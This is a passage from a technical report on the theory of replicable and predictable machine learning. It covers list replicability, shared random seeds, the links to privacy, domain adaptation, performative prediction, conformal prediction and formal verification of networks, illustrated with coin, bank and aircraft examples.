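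The cap gets lower as the number of unknowns grows. Dixon and colleagues showed that a program estimating the chances of heads for *d* coins at once needs a list of at least *d* + 1 answers, and that *d* + 1 is enough. For two coins, each pair of chances is a point in a square, and each answer is a tile covering part of that square. Four tiles meet at each inner corner of a chessboard pattern and only three in a brick-wall pattern, but every arrangement of small tiles has a point where at least three meet.

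For learners that answer yes or no, the corresponding measure is the *VC dimension*. Theorists usually assume that the correct model belongs to a known set, called a class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. Suppose a bank lends to everyone whose score is above some cutoff. Any single applicant can get a yes or a no, depending on the cutoff. But no cutoff accepts one applicant and rejects another with a higher score, so the VC dimension is 1. If a class contains all possible labellings of 100 inputs, its VC dimension is 100.

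Chase and colleagues proved that the list replicability number is at least the VC dimension. For the class of all labellings of *d* inputs, it is exactly *d*. So with 100 inputs, no learner that can reach arbitrarily high accuracy can guarantee that it will return any one model more than 1% of the time.

The proof uses topology, the study of properties that survive continuous change. One of the 100 inputs is an anchor, with its label fixed as yes. Each of the other 99 has a dial that runs from −1 to 1. At −1, the input is common in the data and has the label no. It becomes rarer as the dial turns towards 0, disappears at 0, and then returns with the label yes. Because the label changes only while the input is absent, turning the dials smoothly changes the source of data smoothly. The probability of each model the learner might return therefore changes smoothly too.

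All possible models fall into 100 groups. One group contains the models that answer yes to all 99 inputs. The other 99 are numbered by the input on which a model first answers no, so group 7 contains the models whose first no is on input 7. When dial 7 is at −1, input 7 is common and its right label is no, so an accurate learner almost never returns a model from the all-yes group. When dial 7 is at 1, the right label is yes, so the learner almost never returns a model from group 7. Between these settings, the difference between the two groups' probabilities goes smoothly from negative to positive, so at some point it must be zero and the groups equally likely. The Poincaré-Miranda theorem extends this to many dials at once, so some setting of all 99 dials makes every group as likely as the all-yes group. Each of the 100 groups then has a probability of about 1%, and no single model can be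 more likely than the group it belongs to.

This worst-case result shows that each learner has at least one bad source of data, but the same learner may do much better on others. If all 100 inputs are common in the data and their labels are clear, any sensible learner will return the correct labelling almost every time. Similarly, in the coin example, if the true chance of heads is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, even the unshifted grid produces disagreement only about 6% of the time on average. With the shared offset, that rate is guaranteed for each coin, not just on average over coins.

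### What a shared seed changes

The topological argument still applies to each seed, because fixing the seed makes the learner an ordinary deterministic program with its own bad sources. But the bad sources differ from seed to seed, just as each offset puts the cell boundaries in different places, and any given source is bad for only a few seeds. Two runs that share a random seed can therefore agree 99% of the time on the 100-input problem, although without a shared seed no model could be guaranteed more than a 1% chance of being returned.

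Hopkins and Moran proved that the learner's shared random seed needs at most log₂(1/η) + log₂(1/ρ) bits, rounded up, where η is the best global stability achievable for the problem. If η and ρ are both 1%, the seed needs at most 14 bits.

But a replicable learner has to use random numbers. If a training program makes no random choices, sharing a seed changes nothing, and the cap of 1/2 applies. So the bit-identical training method for medical images, which removes every random choice, can't guarantee the same model from new data.

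The guarantee also depends on when the seed is chosen. For any one data source it holds for most seeds, but a given seed can still fail for some sources. Once a developer has published a seed, the shifted grid is fixed, and if the true value lies on one of its boundaries, retraining with that seed will keep switching between two models. Someone who picks the seed after seeing the data can cause this switching deliberately, or hide it.

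### Problems without any replicable learner

Sharing a seed isn't always enough to make a learner return the same model from new data. Whether it is enough depends on the *Littlestone dimension* of the model class, which is defined by a guessing game. An opponent shows the learner one input at a time, the learner guesses the label, and the opponent then reveals it. The opponent may choose any labels as long as some model in the class agrees with all of them. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner. *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) gives an equivalent definition as the depth of the largest complete tree of questions in which every path of answers fits some model in the class.

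In the bank example, the cutoff lies on a scale from 0 to 1. The opponent shows an applicant with a score of 0.5 and declares the learner's guess wrong. This still leaves half the scale for the cutoff, so the opponent shows an applicant in the middle of that half and does the same again. With 1,024 possible cutoffs, the opponent can force 10 mistakes. If the cutoff can be any real number on the scale, there is no limit to the mistakes the opponent can force, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is only 1.

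Bun and colleagues showed that every class with a finite Littlestone dimension has a globally stable learner, as long as some model in the class fits the data perfectly. Together with earlier work, their result means that no such learner exists when the dimension is infinite. The same holds for replicable learners, so no algorithm can replicably learn an arbitrary cutoff.

Rounding worked for the coin but doesn't work for the cutoff, because the two errors are measured differently. If the estimate for a coin is off by 0.05, the error is always 0.05. The error of a cutoff is the share of applicants whose scores lie between it and the right cutoff, so it depends on how the scores are distributed. If nearly all the scores fall inside one cell of the grid, rounding the cutoff could misclassify most of the applicants. The bank would have to fit the grid to its data, and two samples would then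 produce slightly different grids.

A computer stores only finitely many cutoffs, so strict impossibility doesn't apply to it, and a list of two models is enough however many cutoffs there are. But Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues (2023), in *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability*, found other classes, of Littlestone dimension *d*, that need a list of at least 2^(*d* − 1) models, which is more than half a million for *d* = 20. They also showed that accepting low accuracy hardly helps. On the 100-input problem, even a learner that may be wrong 49% of the time needs a list of at least 51 models. And if no model in the class is guaranteed to fit the data perfectly, as is usual in practice, one list size can work for every level of accuracy only if the class is finite. Hopkins and Moran later showed that a finite Littlestone dimension is again sufficient if the list may grow as the user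 demands more accuracy.

### The price in data, and the link to privacy

For a class H of finitely many models, one of which is exactly right, an ordinary learner needs about log|H|/ε examples to reach an error of ε. In *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*, Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) proved that for some classes a replicable learner needs at least about (log|H|)^(3/2)/ε. If log|H| is 10¹², that is roughly a million times as many. Their theorem covers only classes with a VC dimension of at least 10¹¹, so it shows how the number of examples grows but doesn't give a usable sample size. They also found a learner that nearly achieves this bound on their hard classes, but they don't know whether other classes require even more examples. When no model in the class is exactly right, the number of examples a replicable learner needs is known to grow with the square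 of log|H|.

Theorists took up this kind of stability partly because of *differential privacy*, a standard for protecting the people whose records go into a data set. A learner is differentially private if changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output. *Stability is Stable* shows how to convert a differentially private learner into a replicable one, and vice versa, as long as the number of possible outputs is finite. Either conversion at most roughly squares the amount of data needed, even though differential privacy seems a much weaker requirement, since a replicable learner has to cope with the replacement of every record.

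A developer can turn a stable learner into a private one by splitting the data into many batches, training on each, and releasing a model that comes up often, with some random noise added to the choice. Each person's record is in only one batch, so it can have little effect on which model is released.

The opposite conversion starts from a private learner. With suitable settings, its probability of choosing any given model is nearly the same whichever sample it receives. Two runs can then use shared random numbers to draw the same model. Both go through the same random list of candidate models, each paired with a random number between 0 and 1. Each run stops at the first candidate whose number is below the probability that run gives it. Since these probabilities are similar in both runs, they usually stop at the same model.

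This list may be far too long to search. *Stability is Stable* describes problems that a private learner can solve quickly, but any replicable learner that solved them quickly would also break public-key cryptography. Replicability does have the practical advantage that an auditor can test it by running the learner on pairs of fresh samples with a shared seed and comparing the results. *Reproducibility in Learning* contrasts this with differential privacy, which outsiders cannot feasibly verify just by running the program.

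### Settling for similar predictions

All these results count two models as different if they differ on any input. Two aircraft detectors that put the same boxes around every aircraft would count as different if they disagreed on a single image that would never occur in practice. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2025) therefore studies three weaker requirements. In the table, *d* is the VC dimension and α is the permitted error beyond that of the best model in the class. The last column gives the main term for large *d*, without logarithmic factors.

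| Requirement | What the two runs share | What must agree, with probability 1 − ρ | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learner) | Nothing | Nothing | d/α² |
| Pointwise | Seed | The answer for any one given input | d/(ρ²α²) |
| Approximate | Seed | The answers for all but a share ρ of inputs | d/(ρ²α²) |
| Semi-replicable | Seed and some unlabelled examples | The whole model | d²/(ρ²α²) |

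The pointwise version is close to what a loan applicant might ask of a bank. If ρ is 1%, an applicant has at least a 99% chance of getting the same verdict from two models that the bank trained on data from different customers with the same random seed. This guarantee applies to each applicant separately, so among 100,000 applicants, as many as 1,000 on average could get different verdicts. It also requires about 10,000 times as much data as ordinary learning, because Hopkins and colleagues run an ordinary learner about 1/ρ² times on separate data. They proved that no method can do much better.

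The approximate version can require much less data. If some model in the class fits the data perfectly, two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of inputs, because they can differ only where one of them is wrong. Hopkins and colleagues found that a fixed level of approximate agreement here requires only about as much data as ordinary learning. The problem is harder when labels are noisy, because very different models can then be equally accurate.

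Both versions work for the bank's cutoff. The semi-replicable version also works, and it solves the problem that made rounding fail. If both teams have the same list of applicants' scores, without knowing who repaid, they can build the same grid and round to it. Many developers already share something similar, since they often adapt the same public model with their own data.

All three versions still need shared randomness. Hopkins and colleagues proved that if the VC dimension is at least 2, no accurate deterministic learner can guarantee a 99% probability that its models from two samples will agree on at least half the inputs. This is again a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict how often real networks agree.

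### Same data, inexact arithmetic

Training on the same data can also give different results if the computer makes small errors along the way. *Reproducibility in Optimization* (Ahn, Jain and colleagues, 2022) studies how far apart two such runs can end up on convex problems. In these problems, the program looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by repeatedly measuring the slope and stepping downhill. They are the easiest optimization problems of this kind because a bowl has no separate valleys where the program could get stuck.

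The measure is the squared distance between the final positions of two runs, in the worst case over all surfaces of a given type. Both runs must end at most ε above the lowest point, which rules out a program that ignores the surface. The measured slope may be off by up to δ.

If the surface is smooth and the errors are random with an average of zero, the squared distance is proportional to δ²/(Tε²), where T is the number of steps. More and smaller steps bring the runs closer together, because the random errors average out. Rounding errors may not average out, so for these the squared distance is proportional to δ²/ε², however many steps the program takes. If δ is 0.0001 and ε is 0.01, the runs can end about 0.01 apart, leaving out constants. Demanding ten times more accuracy raises this to 0.1, because a bowl may be nearly flat at the bottom, where a slight error in the slope can move the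 apparent lowest point a long way.

Surfaces with sharp creases are worse, because the slope points in different directions on either side of a crease, so even a tiny error can send two runs different ways. For an ε of 0.01, the usual number of steps is about 10,000, after which the runs can be as far apart as the problem allows. Keeping them within 0.1 of each other takes about a million steps. For this reason, Ahn and colleagues suggest that smoother building blocks might make neural networks more repeatable.

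If the loss surface curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction, two runs that both end near the bottom must also end near each other. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it, but the lower limits on the distance between runs still do.

Ahn and colleagues found that standard gradient descent with small steps reached these limits, and they doubted that faster "accelerated" methods could match it. *Optimal Guarantees for Algorithmic Reproducibility and Gradient Complexity in Convex Optimization* (2023) applies an accelerated method to a surface slightly altered by a term that pulls the answer towards the starting point. When the slope errors are of the rounding kind, the result falls short of the best possible repeatability, and the paper includes a conjecture that this shortfall is unavoidable for the approach.

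### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Its model is a *policy*, a rule that picks an action for each situation. Training is hard to repeat exactly because two actions are often almost equally good, so a tiny difference in the estimates can change which one looks better. This affects everything the program sees afterwards.

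In *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied problems with a limited number of situations, actions and steps. A small problem with 10 situations, 2 actions and 10 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies, about 10³⁰, and existing algorithms can return an enormous number of different policies when run repeatedly on the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found an algorithm that almost always returns a policy from a list whose length is proportional to the number of actions times the squares of the numbers of situations and steps. For the small problem, this is about 20,000, ignoring constant factors. They also proved that if the policies must be close enough to the best one, no algorithm can guarantee a list of fewer than 20 policies for that problem.

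Their main idea resembles the shifted grid. The program puts the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one whose estimated reward is within a certain tolerance of the highest. It picks the tolerance at random, so that an action is unlikely to fall right at the limit. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues added this rule to standard programs for simple control tasks and a video game, and it made training more stable.

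In a clinical trial, every policy that the program tries along the way affects patients, so the final policy is not all that matters. Zhang and colleagues also found an algorithm that limits the whole sequence of policies to a list, though a longer one. Two runs of a replicable learner with the same seed usually return the same policy, but other seeds may lead to any number of different policies. With a list-replicable learner, by contrast, an inspector could in principle examine every policy on the list in advance.

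Such an inspection would be valid only for the environment that produced the list, because Zhang and colleagues assume that its rules stay fixed. Replicable learners similarly depend on both samples coming from one source. If the chance of heads moves from 0.50 to 0.52 between the two sets of flips, the shared grid gives different answers about 20% of the time instead of 6%. If the chance moves by a full cell width, the answers almost always differ, as they should, because the right answer has changed.

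## Limits on guarantees when the environment is open

Replicable learners require data that keeps coming from the same source, which nobody can promise in an open environment. Freezing the model doesn't solve this, because its behaviour over time still depends on its inputs as well as its weights. Four groups of theorems limit what a developer can promise about those inputs, but they all rest on assumptions, and several useful guarantees are still possible.

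### Determinism and foresight

A deterministic network can steer a small aircraft differently on two flights along the same route. If the wind is slightly different on the second flight, the camera takes slightly different pictures and the network gives slightly different commands. Those commands change the aircraft's position, which changes the next picture. An engineer who replays the recorded pictures on the ground will get the same commands every time, but a new flight will repeat the earlier one only if the wind is also the same.

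How far the two flights drift apart depends on whether the loop between the network and its surroundings shrinks small differences or magnifies them. A standard example of magnification is the logistic map, a rule that turns a number *x* between 0 and 1 into 4*x*(1 − *x*). Writing *x* as sin²θ gives 4 sin²θ(1 − sin²θ) = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ. Any error in the angle doubles too, and the gap between two nearby values of *x* roughly doubles per step on average. Two runs that start one ten-millionth apart differ by about 0.0001 after 10 steps and 0.1 after 20. After about 23 steps the gap is of order one, and knowing one run no longer helps predict the other. Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely delays this by only three or four steps.

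The rule involves no chance, and a computer that restarts from the same stored number produces the same sequence. But an observer who knows the starting value only approximately can't predict the sequence's value after 30 steps. Averages are still predictable. For almost every starting value, *x* is below 0.25 on a third of the steps. Many engineered loops shrink differences instead. If an autopilot removes half of any deviation at each step, two slightly different flights converge. Both loops are deterministic, so an engineer can't tell from determinism alone whether a system will amplify small differences or shrink them.

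### Worlds without structure

Forecasting also needs some connection between what a learner has seen and what it will meet. The no-free-lunch theorems describe what happens without one. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a program that guesses each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, based only on earlier days. Over three days, there are eight possible histories of tasty and not tasty oatmeal. Whatever rule the program follows, it makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history. Each guess matches exactly one of the two possible outcomes, so each pattern of right and wrong guesses occurs in exactly one history. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is right half the time on average, including one that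 always expects the reverse of what has happened so far.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a larger example. An unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to say what 0 gives. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and each of the 19 possible answers for 0 occurs in exactly the same number of them, so counting the functions that fit gives no reason to prefer 0, the answer most people would give. Experience with earlier problems doesn't solve this, because using them to predict what the next problem will be like is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

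These theorems give equal weight to every possible world, and in nearly all of those worlds the past has nothing to do with the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that real data sets can be compressed a great deal, whereas data drawn uniformly at random hardly ever can, and reports that neural networks also favour simple patterns. The theorems therefore show that any guarantee about unseen inputs needs an assumption about the world that the data cannot supply, not that learning fails in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that a standard learning method can still have a guarantee relative to such an assumption, for example that it will do nearly as well as the best model in a class the developer has chosen.

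More data doesn't always replace the assumption. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) studies learners that combine data from several related tasks. A learner that is told how closely the tasks are related can learn quickly, but the paper proves that no learner can match the best achievable rate from the data alone, even with arbitrarily many examples per task.

### Learning in one place and working in another

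Developers usually know something about the new conditions, so a more realistic theory lets them assume some similarity to the old ones. Suppose a bank has records of who repaid in one city and wants to lend in another, where it has applications but no repayment records yet. It might assume that the link between an applicant's details and repayment is the same in both cities, which statisticians call *covariate shift*, that the applicants are similar, and that some single rule works well in both cities.

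Three assumptions might help a system that learns from one data distribution and is tested on another: each input has the same label probabilities in both, the inputs are distributed similarly, and some classifier available to the system has low error on both. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that the first assumption isn't enough to guarantee successful learning, even in combination with either of the others. Earlier work had shown that the last two together are enough.

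One of their examples can be adapted to the bank. The bank uses a cutoff on a very fine scale of scores. By coincidence, every applicant in the first city has an odd score and every applicant in the second has an even one, but the two groups are spread almost identically along the scale. In the first city, nobody repaid. In the second, suppose that either everyone with an even score repays or nobody does. Both possibilities are consistent with a single, unchanging link between scores and repayment, and the bank has the same data in both cases. It will therefore choose its model in the same way, and the model's error rates in the two cases must add up to 100%. In at least one case, the bank has at least a 50% chance of being wrong about half the applicants or more. This holds for every learning method and any amount of data of this kind.

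The odd and even scores are artificial, but they represent an ordinary situation. Knowing that the correct label for each exact picture will stay the same is not much help in detecting aircraft, because almost every picture the detector receives is new. The bank would benefit from knowing that one cutoff works in both cities, but it can't check that without repayment records from the second city.

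The applicants also have to look alike. Suppose that everyone in the second city falls into a narrow band of scores that contains 1% of the first city's applicants. However the second city's applicants behave, a single rule can do well in both cities, because mistakes about the band affect at most 1% of applicants in the first. The bank still doesn't know which rule that is. A common remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with the same training data. In one, this remedy reduces the error from 100% to almost zero, and in the other it raises the error from zero to almost 100%.

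These are worst cases, so they don't predict how much accuracy a real network will lose in new conditions. Researchers have to measure that loss. But more data does not always solve the problem. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions about how the two places are related, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of these examples can be unlabelled, which makes them easier to collect. Developers also try to transform the data so that the two places are hard to tell apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this cannot create labels for regions where the training data had none.

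Recent theory gives the learner the option of refusing. In testable learning with distribution shift, a learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new place, and either returns a model with a certificate or rejects the task. It must accept if the inputs in the two places have the same distribution. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sharpened the guarantees behind this approach. For a suitably trained model,

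error in the new place ≤ λ + discrepancy + ε

where the discrepancy measures how differently the inputs are distributed, ε is a small allowance, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single rule in the class achieves over both places. Earlier bounds of this type also included the training error of the best rule. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the discrepancy, but in general only labels from the new place can reveal λ. In the odd-and-even example, λ can be almost 100%. A learner could accept the task and be wrong about everyone without violating its certificate.

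### An environment that does the opposite

Some environments react to the forecaster. For example, a program might forecast a string of zeros and ones by always repeating the last digit, with 0 as its first forecast. An opponent who always produces the opposite of the forecast will generate 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., and the program will be wrong every time. The opponent can do this to any program by running a copy of it and reversing each forecast. The resulting sequence is *computable*, meaning that some program generates it, so every computable forecaster is wrong about every digit of some computable sequence.

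The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this diagonal argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a universal logic of induction, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Solomonoff induction* (2026). The argument also applies to programs that forecast with probabilities, because the opponent can always produce the digit to which the program gives a probability of one half or less. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, credits the statistician Philip Dawid with a related result that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match the observed frequencies.

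The argument produces one bad sequence for each forecaster, and that sequence depends on the forecaster's code. The weather doesn't respond to forecasts in this way, but a rival with a copy of a frozen trading program can. Determinism is a disadvantage against such a rival, because a deterministic program may never guess right, while one that guesses by tossing a coin will be right about half the time whatever the rival does.

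Legg also showed that a forecaster needs a complicated program to learn a wide range of sequences. He measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. If a forecaster can eventually learn every sequence with complexity up to *n* bits, the shortest program for the forecaster must be at least about *n* bits long. If it were much shorter, the sequence that the forecaster cannot learn, which is hardly more complex than the forecaster itself, would be among those it is supposed to learn.

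### What programs can decide about programs

A similar argument limits what automatic checks can establish about software. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. We could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

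Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever outputs "descend". To find out whether a program *P* stops, we could write a new program that runs *P* silently and then outputs "descend". The new program outputs "descend" exactly when *P* stops, so the checker could decide whether any given program stops, which no checker can do.

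Rice's theorem doesn't cover the networks in this report's main example, although people sometimes cite it as a reason why nobody can verify a neural network. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, including those that may run forever. A frozen detector performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size and then stops. If each pixel of a 512-by-512 tile has three colour values between 0 and 255, the number of possible tiles has about 1.9 million digits. That is far too many to test, but it is finite, so a computer could in principle answer any question about the detector's outputs. Ord and Kieu (2003), in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, argue that the diagonal argument yields a contradiction only when a type of machine has to compute its own diagonal function, which a general-purpose computer doesn't have to do to answer questions about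 fixed-size networks.

The theorem is more relevant to a system that writes and runs its own programs, with no fixed limit on their length or running time. A developer may still be able to prove something about a particular such program, but no single procedure will work for all of them.

### Models that change their own data

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, even without an opponent. Drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it up, and a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge an interest rate that makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when developers respond by repeatedly retraining on the new data and deploying the new model.

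In a version of one of their examples, a bank's model uses a single number θ to predict that salaried applicants have a 0.5 + θ chance of repaying and self-employed applicants a 0.5 − θ chance. Because favorable forecasts bring lower interest rates, the actual chances are 0.5 plus or minus (0.2 + 0.25θ). Retraining on plentiful data replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.25θ. Starting from zero, θ becomes 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and settles at about 0.267. Each retraining shrinks the distance to that value to a quarter of what it was, so another bank that started from a different θ would end up with the same model.

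Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The other two numbers depend on the loss, which training minimises. γ is the loss's minimum upward curvature, and β limits how quickly its slope can change as the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. The condition keeps this factor below 1, so differences shrink as they do under the autopilot, instead of growing as in the logistic map.

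If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model forecasts at least one half and 1 whenever it forecasts less. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, as the simple forecaster does against its opponent. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that even when the assumptions hold, retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so developers stop when the updates become small enough.

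A model can be stable without being good. In the bank example, forecasts at the stable point match the outcomes, with an average squared error of 0.179. Setting θ to 0.4 would lower the error to 0.170, even though salaried applicants would have a forecast of 90% and an actual repayment rate of 80%. The forecasts would be less accurate as probabilities, but they would make the outcomes more one-sided and therefore easier to forecast. In other problems the difference is much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes a case in which retraining reliably converges to the worst possible model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

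Later work widened the range of problems in which retraining settles. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) did so by training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. Hardt (2026) showed in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can settle even when the model very strongly influences its data. He assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. For instance, when a video site forecasts how long people will watch each video, the watch time depends on the video's quality as well as on how prominently the site displays it.

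Suppose each extra minute in the forecast adds three minutes to actual viewing, because the site promotes the video more. Without correction, differences between models triple in every round of retraining. Hardt adds a penalty δ for large forecasts, which divides each new forecast by 1 + δ. With a penalty of 6, each round multiplies the differences by 3/7, so retraining settles. The forecasts then give a repeatable ranking of the videos by quality, but each forecast is only a seventh of the actual viewing time. Hardt also shows how to work out the strength of the feedback from two rounds of retraining and correct for it.

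His analysis also covers environments that keep changing. If the penalty is large enough throughout, two systems that start with different models and face the same changes become increasingly alike, even though neither settles on a fixed model. This result assumes unlimited data in every round. With limited data, feedback can also mislead the developer about how well the model works. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider a worst case in which the forecasts come true among an app's existing users, who supply the data, but prove wrong in the wider population. They find a basic tradeoff between changing the world and learning from it. Aviation regulators avoid part of the problem by excluding systems that learn in use.

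### Guarantees about long-run frequencies

Some guarantees require very little knowledge of the environment. *Conformal prediction*, for example, adds a margin of error to any model's output. Suppose a program estimates the distance to other aircraft, and its developers have 99 test cases that they didn't use in training. The 90th smallest of the 99 errors is 120 metres, so the program then reports each estimate plus or minus 120 metres. The true distance will fall within this range at least 90% of the time, however accurate or inaccurate the program is.

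The proof requires only that the 99 old cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

That 90% is an average over both the test cases and the new case. With a particular set of 99 test cases, the actual rate will typically differ from 90% by about 3 percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't cover each type of situation separately. If a tenth of all flights are in haze, the range could be wrong on every hazy flight and right on all the others. And if haze becomes more common after the developers have collected their test cases, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

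Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, found a version that needs no assumption about where the data come from. The program keeps a working miss rate, α_t, and uses it in place of the target α when it sets the margin. After each case, it finds out whether the range contained the true value and makes the adjustment

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ now stands for the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss. The working rate can't drift far below 0, because the program then reports a range that includes everything and cannot miss. Nor can it drift far above 1, because the range is then empty and every case is a miss. Since the working rate stays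 within limits, hits and misses must balance in the long run. After *T* cases, the difference between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

If the working rate starts at the target, the miss rate over 10,000 cases can differ from the target by at most 0.905/50, or 0.0181. It must therefore be between about 8.2% and 11.8%, whatever happens in the environment. After 1,000 cases the limit is 0.181, which allows any miss rate from zero to about 28%. At one forecast per trading day, reaching 10,000 cases would take about 40 years.

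Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily forecasts of how much stock prices would vary. With a fixed margin, the share of correct ranges strayed far from 90% for several stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive margin, the share over two-year periods stayed about as close to 90% as random variation would allow. The guarantee is weaker than this performance, since a useless program that reported everything nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time would also have a miss rate of 10%. The method also needs the true value after each case, which may never be available when a detector overlooks an aircraft. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists several later extensions and calls this kind of guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

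Feedback from the model's own forecasts makes even an average guarantee harder to achieve. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) found that whether conformal prediction can work at the point where retraining settles depends on *L*, the rate at which the data change with the model. In their lending example, *L* is the effect of receiving a loan on the chance of repayment, multiplied by the concentration of applicants near the cutoff. If *L* is below 1, a guarantee is possible but requires about 1/(1 − *L*)² times as much data, or 4 times as much for *L* = 0.5 and 100 times as much for *L* = 0.9.

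If *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the required coverage in every such environment without sometimes giving an empty answer such as "the applicant will either repay or default". To prove this, Mahrous and Di Pietro compare two environments that respond almost identically to any model. One makes repayment slightly more likely than the forecast, and the other slightly less likely. Over many rounds, these shifts add up until almost everyone repays in the first environment and almost everyone defaults in the second. For any fixed amount of data, the shifts can be so small that the learner cannot tell which environment it is in.

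*Regret bounds* offer a different kind of guarantee, which compares a learner with a set of alternatives. Suppose a program averages the daily rain probabilities from 1,024 forecasters, giving more weight to those that have done well so far. Each day's loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so a forecast of 50% always has a loss of 1 bit. If all the forecasters start with equal weight, the program's total loss never exceeds the best forecaster's by more than 10 bits, over any period and for any weather. As Sterkenburg shows, this is because the program's probability for the whole sequence of days is at least 1/1,024 of the best forecaster's, and the base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is 10.

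A forecaster that gave 80% to the actual outcome every day would lose about 322 bits in 1,000 days, so the program would lose at most 332. This doesn't contradict the diagonal argument, because an opponent could still make the program fail badly. All 1,024 forecasters would then fail almost as badly on the same sequence. The bound is therefore little help if all the forecasters are poor. And when forecasts influence outcomes, the bound compares the forecasters only on events that the program's own forecasts helped bring about.

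### Proofs for every input in a stated domain

A developer who needs a guarantee for each act can sometimes get one through *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a network's output meets a condition for every input within stated limits. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both between 0 and 1. One unit computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and replaces any negative result with zero. Another does the same for *x*₂ − *x*₁. The output is the sum of the two units' results, and the developer wants to prove that it never exceeds 1.

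The quick method follows the range of possible values through the network. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the method doesn't account for the two units never both being positive. The developer can tighten it by splitting the problem into two cases. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second unit gives 0 and the first gives at most 1. The other case is the same with the units swapped, so the output never exceeds 1.

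Each such unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network. Practical verification programs combine the two methods, splitting into cases only where the quick bounds are too loose. The proof must also allow for rounding in the computer that will run the network.

The main obstacle for the aircraft detector is stating the domain. A verification program might prove that the reported category for a given picture stays the same when any or all of its pixels change by up to two brightness levels. That proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but practically none that a camera will take. Nobody has a formula for the set of all pictures that show an aircraft in daylight, so nobody can ask for a proof about that set. A useful proof is easier to get for a network whose inputs are a few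 physical quantities, such as another aircraft's distance, direction and speed, because a developer can state limits that cover the whole operational design domain. A proof for distances between 0 and 10 kilometres holds for every encounter within those limits, but it doesn't apply if a faulty sensor reports a negative distance.

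## Experiments on getting identical output from a fixed model

Because of rounding, a fixed language model can give different answers to the same question even when random sampling is turned off. Engineers can now remove these differences completely if the hardware, software and settings stay the same, but doing so usually makes the model run more slowly.

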